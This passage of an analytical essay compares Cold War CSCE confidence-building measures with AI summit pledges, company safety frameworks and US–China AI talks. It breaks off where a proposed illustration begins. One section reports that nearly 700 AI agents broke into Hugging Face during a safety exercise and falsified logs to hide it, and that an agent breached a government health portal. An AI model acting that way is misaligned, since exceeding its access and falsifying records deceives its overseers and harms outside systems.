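Lundin gives much of the credit for contacts between the alliances at Stockholm to four neutral countries: Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. They had already helped before the conference opened. In December 1983, after Moscow had walked out of the missile talks, Swedish diplomats urged the Soviet government to send its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and told it that Western ministers were inclined to come. Gromyko came, and he and Shultz agreed to resume the suspended talks on forces in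 Central Europe.

The neutrals' influence then declined. Their compromise proposals of 1985 failed, which Rittberger and colleagues blame partly on the neutrals' own armies. Switzerland in particular relied on a militia and would not accept limits on its exercises, so it was in a weak position to urge limits on others. In 1986 Britain and West Germany did most of the brokering, which suggests that the talks needed go-betweens, but not necessarily neutral ones.

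Historians' answers depend partly on which archives they use. According to Kosaka, much of the earlier literature came from conference participants, who knew the technical issues well but could not use the classified papers that showed how governments had decided. Kosaka worked mainly in British, French and American archives and acknowledges that this highlights Western Europe. He finds that West European governments had the most influence when relations between the superpowers were poor, and little when they were good. Hotta, who studied Soviet diplomacy, places the decisive struggle in Moscow. The two accounts are compatible, because the British and West German compromise made agreement likely but did not include inspections, which only Moscow could concede.

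Trading one subject for another also had mixed effects. It blocked a military working group at Belgrade, helped produce the 1983 mandate, and held up work on the Vienna Document after 2007.

### The talks that aimed higher

In 1973 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened a separate negotiation in Vienna, on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), to cut the number of troops facing each other in Central Europe. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld, governments expected the MBFR talks to deal with the main military problems between the alliances. The CSCE measures were a small addition, which at first served mainly to justify the word "security" in the conference's name.

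This comparison shows that several conditions cannot explain the CSCE's success on their own. The MBFR talks also began during détente, involved the same Soviet leaders and the same fear of war, and lasted more than fifteen years. Most of Lachowski and Rotfeld's other premises applied to those talks too: only two blocs mattered, the European order was stable, the hostility between the blocs was fairly recent, and the countries shared much of their culture. These conditions may have been necessary for the CSCE measures, but they were not sufficient for an agreement on armies.

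The obvious difference is that the CSCE measures required a smaller first step. A government can stop sending notices at any time but cannot easily rebuild divisions it has disbanded. Lachowski and Rotfeld add that the Soviet Union had more conventional forces than the West and was reluctant to limit them. A balanced outcome would have required larger cuts from Moscow, and the two sides never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had in the area. The CSCE measures avoided this dispute because a state can announce an exercise of 25,000 men without any agreement on the size of its army.

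A less obvious difference was that notification in the CSCE did not depend on troop reductions. NATO's 1979 study notes that the MBFR agenda also included confidence-building measures, known there as "associated measures". But governments offered them only as part of an agreement on reductions, so they could not take effect until the much harder question of troop cuts was settled. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld, the Soviet Union would have preferred the MBFR order, with cuts first and confidence-building afterwards.

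The comparison cannot show that starting small was decisive, because the negotiations differed in other ways too. The MBFR talks were between the two alliances, without the neutral states, and France stayed out. The talks also offered Moscow nothing comparable to the CSCE's principles on frontiers, and they had no closing date to force a decision.

The CSCE and MBFR negotiations were also linked. NATO governments kept their CSCE proposals modest partly to avoid prejudicing the verification and limits they were seeking in the MBFR talks. Later, the long failure of the MBFR talks encouraged governments to look for a different framework, as Rittberger and colleagues observed in 1988.

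The CFE Treaty further weakens the case for starting small. After new talks opened in March 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact took only twenty months to agree on deep cuts in heavy weapons, which was more than the MBFR talks had attempted. Kosaka argues that the Stockholm conference's inspections set a precedent for the CFE Treaty and for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which would support a gradual approach. This is plausible, but by 1989 Gorbachev was already withdrawing troops without waiting for a treaty, so he may not have needed the precedent.

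Starting small best explains what happened before 1985. Under Brezhnev and his immediate successors, the modest negotiation produced a working set of rules and a mandate to improve them, while the ambitious one produced no agreement. After 1985 both kinds of agreement became possible, which suggests that the new leadership in Moscow best explains the later progress.

### A dispute about means

Rittberger and colleagues tried to explain why governments could agree on these measures at all. They described the measures as an evolving security regime in a 1988 paper and again in a journal article, *Toward an East–West Security Regime* (Rittberger, Efinger and Mendler 1990). They define a regime as an agreement whose explicit rules set out what states may do in a particular area. They thought the measures qualified because states were following the rules almost routinely.

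They rank conflicts by how easily governments can settle on common rules:

- Agreement is most likely over goods that each side values for their own sake, whatever the other side gets.
- It is moderately likely when the sides share a goal but disagree about the means.
- It is unlikely over goods that matter only in comparison, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.
- It is least likely when the conflict is about values.

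They place the CSCE measures mainly in the second group. Both alliances said they wanted to build confidence. NATO governments thought this required openness, restraints and verification, while Warsaw Pact governments wanted to halt the arms race and confirm the existing borders.

This ranking may also explain why the MBFR talks failed. Each alliance judged its troop numbers against the other's, which puts force reductions in the third group. But the ranking is a rough guide at best. In the ranking's own preliminary test, conflicts about means had only about an even chance of a co-operative settlement. Two years after the first paper, the CFE Treaty settled a conflict about relative strength.

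Rittberger and colleagues conclude that the type of issue and the changes in American and Soviet policy best explain the hardening. The distribution of power explains less of it, but it does explain why the rules remained limited, because neither superpower would have accepted measures that threatened its military position. They describe their causal analysis as still at a very early stage.

A different body of theory deals with legal form. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states use treaties to make their promises more credible by staking their reputation on keeping them. Governments choose informal agreements because their status is more ambiguous. Such agreements avoid formal and visible pledges, need no ratification, are quick to conclude, and are easier to change or abandon.

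Most of this fits the Vienna Documents. But the Final Act was hardly discreet, since heads of state and government signed it in public. Lipson's argument is also better at explaining why the measures never became a treaty than why they became stricter within the same legal form. Koremenos (2014) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's ideas, so this case can illustrate them, but they cannot prove why the measures hardened.

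### Which conditions were necessary?

Détente, a reforming Soviet leader and working inspectors were each absent from at least one of the four steps, so none of them was necessary for every kind of hardening. Two conditions were present at all four steps: the Soviet Union and the Western states belonged to a forum that kept military measures on its agenda, and the measures did not limit the size of any army.

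Each step also gave Moscow something it wanted: in 1975 a signed text on frontiers, in 1983 a security conference, and in 1986 an early success before larger negotiations. This condition helps separate the successes from the failures, even though it is close to a truism under a consensus rule, where no government agrees to a text that it thinks makes it worse off. In the failures, at Belgrade and in the talks on the Vienna Document after 2011, Western governments brought detailed proposals but offered Moscow little in return.

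Inspections also seem to have required a Soviet leader willing to overrule the General Staff. If Chernenko had lived two more years, the Stockholm conference might have ended with something like the British and West German compromise, which would have hardened the measures much less.

The other conditions probably only helped. Deadlines and brokers sped up agreements that governments were already inclined to make. Practice under the Final Act supplied much of the content of the later rules by showing delegates which clauses were too loose. But they knew about most of these defects by 1977 and could not correct them for another nine years.

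One case cannot support these judgements very firmly. The table has nine conditions and only four steps, and each step depended on the one before, so they are not four separate tests. Scholars have also tended to choose the case because it worked. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, presents it as a "highly prominent, and successful case" from which to learn about theory and practice. Rittberger and Zürn planned about twelve case studies of East–West conflicts to get around this problem, but they began with five areas in which they expected to find a regime, and found regimes in four of them. One was the protection of the Baltic Sea, where the coastal states agreed that they should control pollution, disagreed about how much to do, and signed a convention in 1974. It supports the idea that disputes about means are easier to settle, but a sample of expected successes reveals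 little about what causes failure.

Two later examples from Lachowski and Rotfeld show how much the findings depend on circumstances. In 1996 the parties in Bosnia and Herzegovina adopted measures modelled on the Vienna Document, only months after their war ended. They had a peace agreement and foreign troops to protect it, but no years of voluntary practice. Greece and Turkey had belonged to the CSCE from the start and were both members of NATO, yet they reached no substantial agreement with each other on military confidence-building in the 1990s, while other Balkan states concluded many.

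## What have the AI summits promised, and what has been kept?

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments issued a declaration at each one. None is a treaty, and they contain very little that an outsider could check. The promise that is easiest to check came from AI companies, which agreed at Seoul to publish, by a fixed date, their plans for handling severe risks.

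### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the first declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories were most concerned about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and accepted that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

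Governments promised almost nothing about their own conduct. They "resolve" to co-operate, support research and keep talking, and they "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each country may follow its own approach. The only date is in the closing line, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

A smaller group discussed testing for new models on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, lists ten countries and the EU alongside companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. China was not in this group. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, *Politico* reported that three of the four had not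 yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

### Seoul, May 2024

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a general declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China did not sign it, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future.

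Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, were more specific the next day. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they wanted to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities, such as helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight, could pose "severe risks". They aimed to have proposals for the next summit, in France.

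This was the most promising line in any of the government texts. A shared threshold would have given all governments the same point at which to worry, as the 25,000-troop figure did in 1975. But the ministers had only set an aim and had not agreed what the thresholds should measure.

### What the companies undertook

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included most of the best-known American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

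Each company undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The commitments also set out what a company's approach should include:

- It would assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples.
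- It would describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them.
- If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- It would assign responsibility for all this within the company and report publicly on how it was carrying out the commitments.

The wording resembles that of the Helsinki Final Act. The text says the companies "will" do these things but also calls them "voluntary commitments". The pledge is only partly precise. It sets a deadline, and whether a company has produced the document is a yes-or-no question, but there is no common threshold, so each company decides for itself what counts as intolerable.

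The provisions for checking are even weaker. Companies may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk, though they should share more with their home governments. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and their compliance. Taken literally, this clause would let a company comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

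Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they announce the change and give reasons. This makes sense because nobody yet knows which tests will prove useful, but it also lets a company loosen its framework without breaking the pledge.

### Who published, and what they published

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies shortly after the deadline and found that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise.

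Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. These were all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five from other countries.

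Twelve out of twenty is a poor result for a promise to publish a document. By contrast, NATO counted full compliance with the Final Act's one firm duty, which required governments to disclose military plans. The companies' deadline had also passed at least nine months before these counts.

The published frameworks vary widely in content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

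The main problem is vague wording. At Seoul the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. In their frameworks, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not say who would decide. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no way of measuring them. Measures against losing control of a model, one of the dangers the ministers had named, were mostly descriptions of research still to be done.

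Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clear justification. If so, those companies made their frameworks less useful and broke the Seoul promise to explain changes.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. Scoring also involves judgement, and AI developers have had far less time than airlines to work out their methods. But vague wording still weakens accountability, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise to do something "as appropriate".

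Laws passed outside the summits have made the pledge firmer. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is presumably harder to violate, which gives companies a reason to keep theirs vague.

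### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, which France and India co-chaired in February 2025, had a broader subject. The Prime Minister of Canada published a copy of its statement, which concerns the public interest, digital divides and sustainable development. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities, which include avoiding market concentration, having good effects on jobs, and making AI sustainable. Safety appears there as one of seven qualities that AI should have, alongside "ethical" and "secure". The priorities do not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by this summit.

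ThePrint first counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among the signatories, and HCAMag later reported a total of 64. China signed, but the United States did not, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier.

Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government-backed reference page, later gave 91. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the text sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, or "chakras", with an emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI widely. India's technology minister claimed more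 than $250 billion in infrastructure investment, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China*. Fortune described the week as "thinner on binding commitments".

| Text | Who agreed | United States and China | Date or number on safety | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | None | None |
| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement, 2024 | 10 and 27 countries, each with the EU | United States only | Aim to propose shared thresholds by the French summit | None |
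| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies from both | Framework due by February 2025 | Outsiders can read what companies publish |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 64 signatories | China only | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Both | None | None |

### The calls of autumn 2026

Safety returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026, mostly outside the main summit series, after AI models escaped poorly secured tests and broke into outside systems. In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee standards for containing such models and to keep a register of incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They considered voluntary commitments inadequate, including an accord that six American companies had signed at the White House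 the month before. But the EU's technology chief thought the AI Act was enough to deal with the risk, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the incidents mainly on bad engineering.

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting that produced a "Paris Call". cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* ("AI risks") reports that the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and several other countries took part, as did the US treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut down their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Evaluations are to cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

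The directory could be useful because outsiders could compare companies without searching a dozen websites. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so the Paris Call lacks even the deadline that made the Seoul pledge testable. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth.

HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that by 20 November, 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed the Paris Call, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed a separate Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) announced that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and Barbados planned to hold a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The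 summit was to discuss Guterres's proposal for a framework to help countries manage AI risks. His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. The organisers expected pledges but planned no negotiated text.

The main series continues in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. In NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, the Swiss minister Albert Rosti named two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Switzerland also wants "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its summit delegate, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial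 intelligence* (2026).

### What continues between summits

A group of scientists chaired by Yoshua Bengio released a first draft of an international report on AI safety at Seoul. Governments there resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They have kept this promise, and the latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It cites studies of company safety frameworks and of whether companies kept earlier promises to the White House, but its purpose is to give governments a common understanding of the risks, not to inspect anyone's conduct.

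Government institutes that test AI also formed a network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as co-ordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

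In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on best practice, which Britain's AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how evaluators should choose benchmarks, make their results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. If institutes in different countries test a model by the same method, their governments will find it harder to dispute the result. But the guidance gives no institute the right to test a model. The US government at one point blocked American developers from giving the British institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026.

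The AI summits have no standing review of past promises. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, raises the idea of giving the summits a more permanent structure. For now, private groups such as the Midas Project and SaferAI check whether promises have been kept, and no company or government is obliged to answer them.

### Drift, or a wider table?

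Critics who think the summits have drifted from safety have better evidence in the shared thresholds than in the changes of name. Ministers set themselves a deadline for the thresholds, but it passed, and the next two summits took up other subjects. As for the names, Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit, and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The network of institutes also dropped the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports, but the institutes still work on testing advanced models.

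Others see the broader agenda as a gain. Only 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit, and most countries will have to live with AI systems they had no part in building. Gill points out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, although both can be attacked. Many who came to New Delhi hoped middle-sized powers could find a way to influence a technology that a few American and Chinese companies dominate. A government with no AI industry also has little reason to attend a summit only about the safety of frontier models, but more if access and jobs are on the agenda.

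Both views are partly right, because the later declarations are mostly about different things. The New Delhi text deals mainly with sharing benefits, so it makes little sense to call it a weaker version of the Seoul commitments. On safety alone, though, governments' obligations have not become firmer at any point since 2023. Safety commitments became more precise at Seoul, then less so. Outsiders can verify somewhat more than they could at Bletchley, but mainly because companies have published documents and two jurisdictions have passed laws.

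Wider membership has not made the promises firmer either. The two declarations that both the United States and China accepted, at Bletchley and New Delhi, commit them to almost nothing specific. The most exact texts came out of the Seoul summit, without the Chinese government, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the pledge had published a framework by late 2025.

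## Do the AI summits share the conditions that hardened the CSCE measures?

By December 2026 some of the conditions that had helped harden the CSCE measures existed in AI diplomacy, but mostly outside the summits. The United States and China, which had not both endorsed any one text at Seoul or Paris, were discussing AI directly as part of their trade negotiations. This gave them more to bargain with than they had at the summits, although the summits had more members and a schedule of meetings.

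| Condition | AI summits | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|
| Workable relations between the main rivals | Partly present | Partly present |
| Fixed cycle that reviews compliance | Regular meetings, but no review | Absent |
| Something countable to notify | Absent | Absent so far |
| Means of checking | Absent | Absent |
| Brokers | Present | Absent |
| Matters to trade | Few | Many |
| Shared alarm | Partly present | Partly present |

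### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

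Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the Geneva talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. These different aims need not prevent an agreement, since Moscow and the West also wanted different things from Helsinki.

Contacts resumed in 2026. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another exchange in November.

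Each government published its own account of this agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says both leaders agreed to use the new term. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The lack of a common text matters much more than the difference in names, because neither government can quote an agreed clause to the other the way Western delegates quoted the Final Act at Belgrade.

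Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent's account is one side's oral summary, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether an army was complying. The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

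Their armed forces are also talking. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a working group on the subject met in Washington in early November. Progress on the memorandum has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

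US-China relations are about as hard to classify as US-Soviet relations were in 1986. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. A week after the meeting, Beijing was objecting to reports of new American tariffs, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026).

The improvement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Helsinki measures lasted through two changes of president in Washington and three changes of leader in Moscow before the Stockholm agreement, while the Geneva channel on AI did not last through one change of leader.

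### Regular meetings, no review

The AI summits have hosts until 2028, so governments that want firmer commitments know when they can next ask for them. But the summits, unlike the CSCE's Belgrade meeting, set aside no time for examining whether anyone has kept earlier promises.

The US–China dialogue does not even have a fixed calendar. The two governments schedule each round separately, so either can end the series by not agreeing to another date.

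The American and Chinese navies and air forces have a better model. Under a 1998 maritime safety agreement, their officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. In Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for such encounters over the year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI dialogue could copy this format once it had rules to review.

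That example also shows how easily a channel between only two governments can close. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. By contrast, the Madrid meeting that adjourned over Poland in 1982 would still have had 34 governments if any one had walked out.

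Brokers are easier to find. Switzerland, one of the brokers at Stockholm, will host the 2027 summit, and France, Norway and Finland organised the appeals of autumn 2026. None of them has a formal role in the US–China dialogue, and the two countries may not need a broker while their leaders meet several times a year. If those meetings stopped, a broker could at least invite both leaders to the summits.

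But brokers have interests of their own, as Switzerland did with its militia in 1985. France could face a similar conflict of interest over disclosure rules because it is home to Mistral AI, a leading AI developer.

### Minerals, tariffs and chips

Washington and Beijing have plenty of concessions to trade. The September agreement included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. On 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need, even though its commerce ministry had said the new chip rules violated what the two leaders had agreed. According to the Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

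The AI talks are part of the same bargain. The first round took place inside the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the AI talks senior negotiators with something to offer, but it also exposes them to the trade dispute, since the truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Linking issues had the same mixed effect in the CSCE.

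Advanced chips are the obvious thing for China to request, but they are also the hardest concession for the United States to make. In 1975 the Soviet Union wanted a text on frontiers, which Western governments could sign without weakening their armies. Chips, by contrast, would help Chinese companies catch up in the technology under discussion. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Washington is tightening its limits on chips. China may have to settle for lower tariffs or the status of an equal partner in managing AI, either of which Washington could grant much more easily.

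### What counts as an incident?

The incidents of 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments a reason to talk. In the best-known one, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases.

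Such an event creates much the same problem as an unannounced exercise near a frontier. A government whose hospital network fails may not know whether a foreign AI agent escaped from a test, a criminal directed the agent, or another state ordered the attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that, because the major powers deeply distrust each other, they could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A quick message from the other government might prevent that mistake.

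But the alarm has not led to a common policy. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each side therefore fears the other's AI as well as accidents with its own. Fearing a rival's AI gives each side a reason to disclose less. In the CSCE, too, shared fear did not determine when the rules hardened.

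Governments would also have to agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if the target were in the other country, even if it did no damage, but it might not meet Chan's.

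An incident report is also a weaker measure than a notice of manoeuvres, for two reasons. It arrives after the event, so it can correct a misunderstanding but cannot give advance warning. And it requires a government to admit that something went wrong, which announcing an exercise did not. A government that reports an escaped agent may face questions about negligence or a claim for damages.

### What the companies know

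The Soviet General Staff kept secrets from foreign governments, and sometimes apparently from Soviet diplomats, but it worked for the state, so Gorbachev could disclose its information when he overruled Marshal Akhromeyev. A US president who wanted to notify Beijing of a large training run would first have to get the facts from a private company. Triolo makes the same point about incidents, arguing that both governments would need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious ones before the governments could inform each other. The EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 are useful beginnings for such systems, although neither was written for diplomacy.

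AI developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, which NATO governments did not have when they named the divisions in an exercise. A developer that reveals the size and date of a training run tells competitors when to expect its next product, and a description of the method could help them copy it.

Software is also harder to count than tanks. Satellites can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it in full, so one hidden copy can become many, unlike a hidden tank.

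The CSCE went eleven years without a right of inspection, so the AI summits' lack of one does not rule out a first step. But states could partly check the early notices of military manoeuvres using satellites and attachés, which would reveal much less about AI.

### Proposals since 2021

Early proposals dealt mainly with armed forces. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating close together. They also proposed a commitment to strict human control over nuclear launch decisions. Biden and Xi's statement in Lima came close to such a commitment.

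Shoker, Reddie, Barrington and colleagues (2023) moved the discussion to general-purpose models in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop that OpenAI held with a Berkeley research laboratory. They described six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing incident information, published descriptions of models and systems, marking AI-generated content, joint testing and simulation exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. The channel announced in September 2026 combines the first two. Like the 1975 measures, all six depend largely on what each participant chooses to reveal.

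*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) sets out six approaches to checking operations that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Because the approaches are largely independent, a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested, whereas the negotiators at Stockholm could rely on existing equipment such as binoculars and cross-country vehicles.

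In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised a form of access that needs no new hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than one who reads its published framework. But as a confidence-building measure between states, this is closer to the observers of 1975 than to the inspectors of 1986, because the company admits the evaluators voluntarily. Their presence would not let Beijing check an American claim unless it trusted the evaluators or had access of its own.

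Experts suggest smaller steps for the US–China dialogue. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest subject would be how each government sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such exchanges would not oblige either side to act, but they might help both agree on what counts as an incident.

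### An illustration: Stockholm's rules for a training run

The following rules adapt the main provisions of the Stockholm Document to a large training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, to see which provisions would still work. No government has proposed these rules.

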